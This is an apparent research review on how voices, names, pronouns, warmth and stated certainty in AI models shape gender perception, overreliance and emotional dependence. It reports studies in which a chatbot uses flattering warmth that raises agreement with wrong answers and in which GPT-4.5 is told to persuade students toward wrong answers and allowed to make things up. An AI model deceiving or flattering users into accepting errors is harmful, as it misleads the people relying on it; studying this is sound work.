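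Pitch alone is a poor guide to whether a voice will sound gender-ambiguous. In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) collected six voices that listeners in earlier studies had judged ambiguous. The voices' average pitches ranged from 124 hertz, close to a typical man's, to 249 hertz, well above a typical woman's.

De Cet and colleagues call a voice "ambiguous" if it mixes masculine and feminine traits. A genderless voice would have no gendered traits, which they consider impossible. Listeners may wonder whether an ambiguous voice belongs to a man or a woman, but a genderless voice would give them no reason to ask.

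### Ambiguous on average

A voice can get a neutral average rating even if no one hears it as neutral. Suppose 100 people rate a voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The average is 3 if everyone chooses 3, but also if 50 people choose 1 and 50 choose 5.

The creators of Q, a synthetic voice, wanted to counter sexist stereotypes, according to VOA's *Alexa, Are You Male or Female?*. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite two of Q's producers as saying that only half of 4,500 listeners rated the voice as ambiguous, while the other half split equally between rating it male and rating it female.

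Mooshammer and Etzrodt's own experiment had a similar result. They randomly assigned 343 German speakers to hear a male, female or ambiguous voice talk about aeroplanes (chosen as a male topic), love (female) or penguins (neutral). The assistant was always called Kim, a name that both men and women have in Germany. On the five-point scale, the male voice averaged 1.22, the female voice 4.90 and the ambiguous voice 2.82.

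Only 20 per cent of those who heard the ambiguous voice chose the midpoint, while 46 per cent leaned towards male and 34 per cent towards female. Most were unsure, since only about a quarter chose one end of the scale or the other, compared with about 90 per cent for the gendered voices. Fewer than 20 per cent may have heard no gender, because the midpoint meant "neither/I cannot judge".

The topic had no significant effect on the gender people heard. But people who thought of their topic as female rated the ambiguous voice about two points closer to the female end of the scale than people who thought of theirs as male. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that listeners use context to decide an ambiguous voice's gender. The voice could also influence how people see the topic, since someone who hears a woman's voice talking about penguins may then rate penguins as a more feminine topic.

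Some evidence suggests that pictures can influence the gender people hear in a voice. *The Influence of Visual Context on the Perception of Voice Assistant Gender* tested Quinn, Siri's neutral voice. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that listeners tended to hear Quinn as female, especially while seeing a portrait of a woman. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect. Still, a company that pairs a neutral voice with a feminine avatar or name should expect some people to hear the voice as female.

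Other neutral voices have been heard as male more often than female. In *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, Längle, Schlögl and colleagues (2024) played a German voice designed to sound non-binary to 161 people, of whom 105 heard a man, 16 a woman and only 40 a non-binary speaker. According to De Cet and colleagues, the ambiguous voice that Tolmeijer and colleagues used in their trust experiment was rated "58% male and 42% female", so listeners mostly disagreed about its gender rather than agreeing that it had none. Blakemore's article in National Geographic adds that participants consistently gave that voice a gender even though they could answer "undecided".

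Evidence is mixed on whether non-binary people welcome genderless voices. The team that created a voice called Sam had worked with non-binary and transgender people, and non-binary respondents to its survey rated Sam highly for trust and intelligence. But when De Cet and colleagues played Sam and five other voices to 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in the United Kingdom, Sam ranked last for trustworthiness. Non-binary listeners found the six voices less trustworthy and less human-like than men and women did.

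De Cet and colleagues told half the listeners in advance that the voices were ambiguous. They write in their abstract that this made non-binary listeners more critical, but their results suggest the opposite. The non-binary listeners who had *not* been told gave the lowest trust ratings and disliked the voices more than those who had been told.

### What gender is ChatGPT?

A text-only chatbot has no pitch or resonance, but people can still give it a gender. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five studies with 1,552 people in total. In four, participants watched short videos of someone using ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising an article. In the other, participants read only that ChatGPT was a chatbot that could hold conversations.

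| Task | People | Male | Female | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "male" or "female" | about 250 | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Choose "male", "neutral" or "female" | about 100 | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Give ChatGPT a first name, without a video | 400 | 69% | 17% | 15% |
| Give ChatGPT a first name, after a video | 150 | 72% | 13% | 15% |

Wong and Kim report higher shares of male names, 81 and 85 per cent, because they exclude names that participants classed as neither male nor female. The most popular name was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but male names still dominated when names beginning with "Ch" were excluded.

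The paper's title is accurate, but it leaves out that 93 per cent of people chose "neutral" when they had the option. That fits the Verasight survey, in which most Americans said the same. The forced choice and the request for a human name show which way people lean when they have to imagine a person, but not that people normally think of ChatGPT as a man.

Whether people saw ChatGPT as more male or more female also depended on what it was doing. In the last study, 300 people watched it either summarise text or give a user emotional support, and rated its gender on an eight-point scale with a midpoint of 4.5. The average rating was 4.13 for summarising, on the male side, and 4.83 for emotional support, on the female side (*d* = 0.56). (The paper's description of the scale labels the ends the other way round, but its analysis treats higher scores as more female.) Wong and Kim argue that people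 associate competence with men and warmth with women. If so, a company can't settle which gender people see in a text chatbot just by choosing neutral wording, because the impression may change with the user's next request.

These studies tested the ChatGPT of early 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated them exactly with current models. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, and also cites research since those studies that found people tend to see other gender-neutral chatbots as male. In October 2026, 1,060 American adults each held five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The researchers instructed the model to write in one of seven ways in each chat, from "very masculine" to "very feminine".

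When Fadaei and colleagues told the models to write in a way that was "neither masculine nor feminine", participants rated them 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. This result may not apply to the models' ordinary style, since they were following an instruction. Participants also knew that their task was to judge gender, so they probably looked for it harder than most users would.

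Participants' explanations show that small cues can suggest a gender in text. Models instructed to be feminine wrote "aww" and called people "sweetie", while those instructed to be masculine gave short, blunt replies. Subject matter could outweigh style, as when one person found a "very feminine" model slightly masculine because it could discuss mixed martial arts and reminded them of the men in their family.

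In Japanese, the choice of word for "I" can make text more gender-neutral. When ChatGPT called itself 私 in an experiment by Fujii and colleagues, people more often saw it as ambiguous or genderless than as feminine.

### An assistant that confuses "flour" with "flower"

Supporters of neutral voices hope that people will treat them better as well as hear them differently. The most relevant experiment is Mahmood and Huang's (2023) at Johns Hopkins University, reported in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*. The paper doesn't show that people interrupted the gender-neutral assistant "far less", although a popular account of it, *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?*, says they did.

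Mahmood and Huang analysed data from 40 people, 21 women and 19 men, who each ordered shopping from six assistants through a mock smart speaker. A hidden experimenter chose the assistants' replies. Two assistants had a feminine voice, two a masculine voice and two an ambiguous one, and all had names like Galaxy and Mist. Each made one planned mistake, confusing words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". After correcting the mistake, one assistant in each pair apologised and the other offered a $10 credit.

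The voice's gender had no significant effect on whether people interrupted the assistant during its mistake (*p* = .435), but men interrupted significantly more often than women (19.8 per cent of the time versus 9.6 per cent). There were only about 33 such interruptions, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the three voices.

The popular claim may come from another measure, which counted the other times that a person and an assistant talked over each other. With the ambiguous voice, this happened 0.08 times per session when the assistant apologised and 0.33 times when it offered the credit. Both figures are for the ambiguous voice, so the difference suggests that apologies help, not that neutral voices do. The three voices did not differ significantly on this measure (*p* = .849).

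People rated the feminine voice the most human, with an average of 3.36 on a scale from 1 (robotic) to 5 (human), compared with 2.96 for the masculine voice and 2.59 for the ambiguous one. They also rated the ambiguous voice less warm than the feminine one (3.79 against 4.03), and the feminine voice more competent than the masculine one. Men smiled, nodded or otherwise reacted without words about twice as often to feminine assistants as to masculine ones.

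However, participants heard the "ambiguous" voice as fairly masculine, rating it 3.93 on average on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). In a pilot test, 16 people had rated it 3.25. Mahmood and Huang had made it by raising the masculine voice by two semitones, which would take a typical man's voice from 110 hertz to only about 123. Participants were therefore mostly comparing a woman's voice with a man's voice and an altered version of that man's voice. The alteration may also have made it sound robotic.

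### Less stereotyping, or less humanlikeness?

The best evidence on stereotypes comes from Mooshammer and Etzrodt. They asked listeners to rate each voice for "instrumental" traits, which are about getting things done and are stereotypically male, and "expressive" traits, which are about warmth and are stereotypically female.

| Voice | Instrumental traits (out of 5) | Expressive traits (out of 5) |
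|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.21 | 2.05 |
| Ambiguous | 2.97 | 2.28 |
| Female | 3.25 | 2.47 |

People rated the female voice as more expressive than the male one, in line with the stereotype, and the ambiguous voice fell in between. That could mean listeners applied the stereotype less to the ambiguous voice. But the average would also fall in the middle if they stereotyped just as much, with those who heard a man rating the voice as cold and those who heard a woman rating it as warm.

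The cooperation game avoids this problem because its players read a label. They cooperated with non-binary and genderless bots at rates between those for "male" and "female" ones. In another experiment by De Cet's team, people who had heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to give a gender to the robots they sketched. So neutral cues probably weaken some gendered assumptions.

How much a neutral voice helps may depend on the voice its designers started with. Mahmood and Huang raised the pitch of a man's voice and found that it seemed less warm than a woman's. Tolmeijer and colleagues lowered a woman's voice by three semitones, and Mahmood and Huang report that it attracted much the same stereotypes as the feminine voice. Listeners may still have heard something of the original speaker, which would explain both results.

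The evidence that neutral voices seem less human is weaker. De Cet's six ambiguous voices scored between 1.84 (Sam) and 5.42 (Fable) for humanlikeness, on a scale from 0 to 6. Fable was the only one with a British accent, which may have raised its score with British listeners. An ambiguous voice can evidently still sound very human, so the robotic sound of the Johns Hopkins voice was probably a fault of that recording.

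A genderless voice may be a commercial disadvantage. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2024) reports five studies in which 3,684 people rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. The ambiguous voices made people uneasy, which Mohsenin and Munz attribute mainly to unfamiliarity.

If they are right, the unease should fade as people hear more of these voices, but products offer few of them. For *RealityTest* (2026), one researcher labelled the ten preset voices of OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model by ear and counted six female, three male and one neutral. Researchers studying ElevenLabs' flirtatious voices found only one gender-neutral voice in their first look at the company's catalogue, representing an "androgynous, ageless being".

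## Do human-like cues make people rely on wrong answers?

No published experiment seems to have changed only an assistant's name, gender or pronoun and counted how many of a current model's wrong answers people accepted. Most experiments so far measured how much people liked or trusted an assistant, not whether they believed it when it was wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats human-like language as the most fundamental feature of AI models that can lead people to rely on them too much. There is some evidence that a warm writing style makes people agree with wrong answers more often. How certain an answer sounds, and whether people learn that earlier answers were wrong, seem to matter much more.

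### Why more trust isn't always overtrust

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana and Ben each accept 80 of its answers, but not the same 80.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 80 |
| Ben | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 |

They rely on the assistant equally often and might well report equal trust in it on a questionnaire, but Ben accepts four times as many wrong answers. He accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so he isn't telling them apart. He also rejects 16 right answers, a mistake researchers call underreliance.

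Suppose the company gives the assistant a human name, and Ana starts accepting 84 answers. If the four extra answers are right, she accepts every right answer and the name has helped her. If they are wrong, she accepts 8 of the 20 wrong answers, which doubles her rate of accepting wrong answers from 20 to 40 per cent. Her total is 84 either way, so a researcher who counted only the total, or asked only how much she trusted the assistant, couldn't tell whether the name had caused overtrust.

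In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's suggestions on 122 low-confidence questions, most of which the model got wrong. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

### "Amazing question!"

*The Decision to Verify* is the best test of a human-like cue so far. In the study, 199 people answered six obscure factual questions, and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it named either the Champawat tigress (right) or a mosquito (wrong).

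The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis and emotional words. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web before choosing one of four options.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that someone would choose the chatbot's wrong answer (*p* = .030). The paper stresses that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right answer, just missing significance (*p* = .057). The two effects are too similar to show that warmth works differently on wrong answers. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more inclined to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong. That would still cause overtrust when the chatbot was wrong, but the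 evidence is weak because the effect across all answers was not significant (*p* = .077).

Warmth also did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (*p* = .347). Agreement could rise without accuracy falling because each question had three wrong options, and people could switch from one wrong option to the chatbot's. The estimate does point towards lower accuracy, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

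Two features of the experiment may have hidden part of the effect. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the contrast was modest. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This may have removed not only people who weren't trying but also some of those who overtrusted the chatbot most.

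The warm style also combined several cues. Its closing offer included the words "I'd be happy to dive in with you", which added at least one "I" to every answer. The experiment can't show whether people responded to the emojis, the compliment or the pronoun.

### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested a cue that included a name. They gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to check documents containing planted errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee named ALEX-3 or a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups.

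Overall, the supposed author made no significant difference to how well managers found the errors. The researchers scored the managers from 0 to 1, counting both missed errors and correct passages wrongly flagged. The average score was 0.48 when the supposed author was the AI tool and almost exactly the same when it was ALEX-3.

The result was different for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, as 23 per cent of those in the initial survey reported. These managers averaged 0.44 with the AI tool and about 0.07 less with ALEX-3, a drop of roughly 16 per cent. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the finished work to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

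*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives an example of how a name might shift blame. One manager's company had an AI agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?", which leaves out whoever decided to use Kevin for the job.

Some public accounts make the finding sound more general than it was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where most of the researchers work, says that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when the AI was framed as an employee. It doesn't mention that the framing had no effect among managers in general, but The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) makes this clear.

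The result for the smaller group is also uncertain. If 23 per cent of the managers in the experiment belonged to it, each version of the story had only about 60 of them. The versions also differed in more than the name. ALEX-3 had a job, a place on the chart and six months' service, whereas managers had "recently started using" the AI tool. People might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system that had been in place for six months.

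Managers in the same group who read about the human Alex, with the same six months' service and place on the chart, did not check the work any less well. So a name and a job don't make managers careless about everyone's work, though they may make them careless about an AI's. To test the effect of the name alone, the researchers would have to compare ALEX-3 with an otherwise identical AI employee that had no name.

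### Six countries and a game of trust

The largest experiment on human-like design measured trust rather than whether people accepted wrong answers. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, who each chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23 per cent mentioned the speed of its replies, and fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness.

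The researchers then used these answers to design an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They changed two sets of features:

| | Less human-like | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot emoji; fast, even, neutral replies | Person emoji; a name such as Alex; informal language and emojis; replies that varied in speed and length |
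| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic; asked social questions; adapted to the user's style |

Each person met one of the four combinations and knew it was an AI. On a five-point scale, the human-like design alone raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.20 points, the sociable manner alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, to keep or send to the chatbot. Any points sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. With about 600 people per version, the margin of error is about ±0.11 standard deviations, so any effect on this kind of trust is probably small. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either, although people wrote more to the most human-like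 version (*d* = 0.25).

The experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues can't show what they conclude from it, that human-like design in ordinary conversations "did not produce the hypothesized harms of over-trust". Participants who sent points were betting on the chatbot's generosity, which has little to do with whether its answers are correct. A person could send nothing to a chatbot and still believe everything it wrote about medicines. The researchers also didn't count the wrong answers that people accepted.

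The results also varied by country. The most human-like version seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the human-like design without the sociable manner reduced both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may know human-like machines well enough to notice when one seems inauthentic. The informal language could also explain the drop, because Japanese marks politeness in its verbs and a casual tone from a stranger can seem rude.

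The significant results may be due to chance. Each version had only about 100 people per country, too few to detect most small effects. The researchers compared three human-like versions with the least human-like one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons (3 × 6 × 6). Even if the designs had no effect, about five of these would be significant by chance.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the country results are exploratory and do not support "definitive country-level conclusions". In their abstract, they are less cautious and state that the effects depended on culture. The design may well work differently in Brazil and Japan, but this evidence isn't strong enough to base a chatbot's name on in either market.

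### Seeing intelligence or seeing feelings

Schimmelpfennig's human-like versions seemed no more intelligent or competent than the others, which may be why people didn't trust them more. Other research also suggests that people rely on an assistant because they think it is capable, not because they think it has feelings.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people how capable they thought an AI model was of various mental states. Participants then made decisions and could revise them after seeing the model's advice. Those who attributed more intelligence to the model, such as an ability to reason or plan, followed its advice much more, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, tended to follow it less.

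The result challenges the simple theory that seeing a mind in software makes people rely on it, because the kind of mind seems to matter. But the result is a correlation, since the researchers did not control what people believed. For instance, someone who has used AI a lot might both doubt that it has feelings and know when its advice is good. Following more advice also isn't necessarily overtrust, as the example of Ana shows.

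Kadambi and colleagues did control how the chatbot behaved. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence in conversations with 58 people, and the same levels of two kinds of empathy with another 57. Both groups rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

| Change from minimal to maximal | Perceived humanlikeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
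| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy (understanding the user) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) | +0.5 | No significant effect |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier may achieve little. It is sensible to trust a more competent chatbot more, but dangerous when a chatbot sounds competent and is wrong. Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether people also believed the chatbot's mistakes.

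### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

An experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a pronoun affects how people respond to wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists it in a table of earlier research. People used an AI search engine to find medical information. The search engine sometimes gave wrong answers and expressed doubt about them, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

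Kim and colleagues found that when a search engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the two wordings differ in effect. If they do, "I" made people more careful, which is the opposite of what critics of the word fear. The study used a fictional search engine with prepared answers, so it didn't test a current model.

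One experiment with wrong answers comes close to isolating the effect of a pronoun, and none isolates the effect of a name or gender. Cohn and colleagues isolated the effect of "I", but they used only answers they believed to be correct.

The doubt itself probably matters far more than the pronoun. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4 per cent after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88 per cent after "I'm sure it's", although both phrases contain "I". Some of the other phrases allow a rough comparison of wording with and without the pronoun:

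| | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | "I'm not sure, maybe it's": 4% | "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's": 4% |
| Certain | "I'm completely sure it's": 92% | "With high certainty it's": 92% |

These phrases don't match exactly, and each probably had only about 25 responses, since every percentage is a multiple of four. The figures also cover reliance in general, not just reliance on wrong answers. Even so, the gap of more than 80 points between phrases expressing doubt and certainty is much larger than the effect of any human-like cue in these experiments.

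### Do people notice when an assistant is wrong?

A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links to sources were more useful because they increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

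*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn from experience which assistants to believe, but only if someone tells them the correct answers. In one of four experiments, 420 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. About half the students got this advice in a conversation with GPT-4.5, which argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student had been very sure of.

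The table shows how many of the students who had conversations switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

| The AI's first four answers | Students learned the correct answer each time | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who were told the correct answers became far more sceptical of an AI that kept getting things wrong. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. But students who knew from feedback that the AI had been right four times were the most likely to accept its first wrong answer. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen.

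These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. Its arguments clearly made students more likely to switch to the wrong answer. On the fifth question, 42 per cent of those who had a conversation with it switched, compared with 17 per cent of other students, who saw only a one-line message stating the supposed answer.

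In another of the experiments, participants took advice from either GPT-5 or a real person, without being told which. They chose GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent of the time, even though 94 per cent of those who dealt with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. People evidently believed GPT-5 without mistaking it for a person, which suggests that seeming human isn't the main reason people follow advice. GPT-5 may have had the advantage because it knew more and wrote messages about four times as long. A more human-like GPT-5 might have persuaded even more people.

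## Do names and gendered voices deepen emotional dependence?

Nobody has shown that a human name, a pronoun or a gendered voice makes people emotionally dependent on an assistant. The best evidence comes from a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to an assistant with a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. In the first version of the paper, a voice of the opposite gender was associated with slightly more dependence, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, and it is unclear exactly which people were compared. Evidence from companion chatbots suggests that people who are already attached care more about how a chatbot talks than about what it is called.

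Dependence is harder to study than trust because it takes time to develop. People can say how much they trust a chatbot financial adviser called David after one short chat, but few would be distressed to lose it. To study dependence, researchers have to keep people talking to the same chatbot for weeks, and many will drop out.

### Four weeks with Ember or Sol

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults in the United States used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

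The two voice modes differed only in ChatGPT's instructions. For the engaging voice, Fang and colleagues told it to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. For the neutral voice, they told it to be formal and efficient whatever the user was feeling. Within each mode, half the participants heard Ember, which sounds male, and half heard Sol, which sounds female. The trial therefore varied the voice's gender separately from its manner, unlike the experiment with the self-driving car Iris.

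Each week, participants rated five statements about their dependence from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One was "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", and another was about being unable to bear losing access to it.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent. The difference was 0.17 points on a 1-to-4 scale for loneliness, and 0.16 points for dependence. A 0.16-point difference would result if about one person in six rated their dependence a full point higher and everyone else answered as before.

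The direction of this result is surprising if dependence grows out of trust, because American drivers trusted a self-driving car more when its voice matched their own gender. Romantic interest could explain the difference, but none of the five statements about dependence mentions romance.

### Why the voice result is uncertain

Fang and colleagues call this kind of analysis exploratory because they had not planned the trial around it. They preregistered two research questions, one about the engaging voice and one about personal conversations. Whether the voice matched the user's gender was one of 16 additional measures, which also included personality, attitudes to AI and several kinds of empathy. Testing 16 measures against four outcomes gives 64 possible comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance.

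The paper is also unclear about which people the result describes. The text refers to voices of the opposite gender, but the table labels the same figures "Gender = Female, AI = Male". Taken literally, that label covers women who heard Ember but not men who heard Sol.

Text users are another problem, because gender match is coded as 0 for different and 1 for the same, and neither value fits someone who only typed. About 327 people used text, and roughly the same number would have heard a voice of the opposite gender. If the researchers left out the text users, they compared two groups of voice users, as the description implies. If they coded text users as 0, about half of the "different" group never heard a gendered voice, and the result partly compared text with speech. Assigning a gender to the text version would also make little sense, since only 5 per cent of the Americans Verasight surveyed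 called ChatGPT male and 7 per cent called it female.

Dropout could also have distorted the comparison. Only 39 per cent of the 2,539 people enrolled finished the trial. If people who disliked their assigned voice were more likely to leave, the remaining Ember and Sol users may have differed systematically, despite random assignment.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper, is more cautious. Its abstract lists three modes and three types of conversation as the experimental conditions, and reports that they had no significant effects on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. It doesn't mention the voice's gender, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier finding. Until another trial tests the question directly, the opposite-gender result justifies more research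 but is a poor basis for choosing a voice.

The trial found no significant effects, but it may have missed small ones. With about 327 people in each mode, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. In their analysis of the final week, Fang and colleagues also adjusted for each person's dependence at the first weekly survey, because they wanted a starting score from people who had already used the chatbot. If a voice had made people more dependent within days, this adjustment would have removed part of its effect.

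The engaging voice kept people talking slightly longer than the neutral one, by about 0.6 minutes a day. According to the later abstract, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. These findings don't establish that a lively voice leads to dependence by increasing use, because participants chose how much to talk. Those who were already lonely or becoming dependent may have talked to ChatGPT more.

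An average across ordinary users could also hide a strong effect on a few. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite evidence that emotional conversations with chatbots are uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, also reports a study that followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. That study is more likely to find such people, but its users chose how much to talk, so it can't show whether the voice caused any dependence.

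### Does creating a companion strengthen the bond?

People in the trial could not choose the voice they heard. Users of companion chatbots often choose the chatbot's name, gender and appearance, and making those choices might itself create a bond. Psychologists call one version of this the IKEA effect, in which people value things more when they have put work into making them.

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested this by varying a chatbot's appearance. They had 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. A third had no avatar (a picture of the chatbot), a third chose one from a gallery, and a third created one by describing it in words. Creating an avatar increased rapport, the feeling of getting on well with the chatbot. Differences between the three groups accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in rapport.

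Rapport was one of six main outcomes, which also included trust, engagement and satisfaction. Its *p*-value of .013 would not meet a strict correction for six tests, which requires a value below about .008. Each avatar group also had only about 54 people, so the result needs repeating. Dependence was not among the main outcomes, and ten minutes would have been too short to measure it.

A name might work the same way, but typing "Luna" takes much less effort than designing a face. If the work of creating something produces the bond, choosing a name should have a smaller effect than creating an avatar. But a user may repeat the name hundreds of times and rarely look at the picture, which could strengthen the name's effect. Brandt and Wang tested neither possibility.

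Brandt and Wang also varied the chatbot's writing style. Half the participants had a chatbot with a fixed style, and half had one that adapted its style to theirs from message to message. People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot (*d* = 0.35) and rated it as less adaptive (*d* = 0.48). Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox, and suggest that the shifting style made the chatbot seem incoherent and that people want a companion to have a stable character. If they are right, consistency may strengthen a bond more than imitation does.

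### Do people name what they already love?

A survey would probably find that people who have named their chatbot are more attached to it. Naming may strengthen attachment, but people may also become attached first and then name the chatbot or call it "she". This order is especially plausible for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which users don't have to name. Someone who starts calling it "Leo" after six months of nightly conversations is probably already fond of it.

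Replika users name their companion during setup, before they can become attached to it. But everyone does this, whether they quit after a day or stay for three years, so researchers can't compare Replika users who chose a name with those who didn't.

A company could separate the two explanations while still letting every user name their chatbot. For example, it could ask a randomly chosen half of new users to pick a name during set-up and leave the others to find the option in a menu. Everyone would complete the dependence questionnaire after eight weeks.

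| | Asked to choose a name | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Share who named the chatbot | 90% | 30% |
| Average dependence (1 to 5) | 1.56 | 1.50 |

Suppose also that, among the people the app did not ask, those who chose a name average 1.85 and the rest average 1.35. That gap of 0.5 looks like a large effect of naming. But asking for a name raised the overall average by only 0.06, and it changed what 60 per cent of people did. The effect of naming on those people is:

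(1.56 − 1.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10

Most of the 0.5 gap would then come from the kind of people who name a chatbot unprompted. The calculation assumes that the request affects dependence only by getting people to choose a name. The company would also need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06, if dependence scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

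No published trial seems to have randomised only an assistant's name or pronoun and measured dependence over several weeks. The MIT and OpenAI trial comes closest because it randomised the gender of the voice, but every participant talked to a product called ChatGPT, so the name did not vary.

### What companion users write

Nguyen and colleagues looked for dependence in real conversations instead of questionnaires. They analysed 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out any that were only fictional role-play. They searched for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's independence. Separately, they looked for signs that the relationship had done harm.

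At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5 per cent. The first figure is high partly because it counts a history even if only one message qualifies. Across all the histories, 9.8 per cent of users' messages showed such a behaviour. If every message had that chance independently, a conversation with only ten messages from the user would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one such message. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single sign means much, and that recurring combinations, such as distress together with deferring to the chatbot's judgement, deserve more attention.

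These conversations can't show what effect a name has, because nearly all the companions would have had one. Replika users choose a name, and Character.AI's characters come with names their creators chose. The donors may also differ from other users, since only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their chats.

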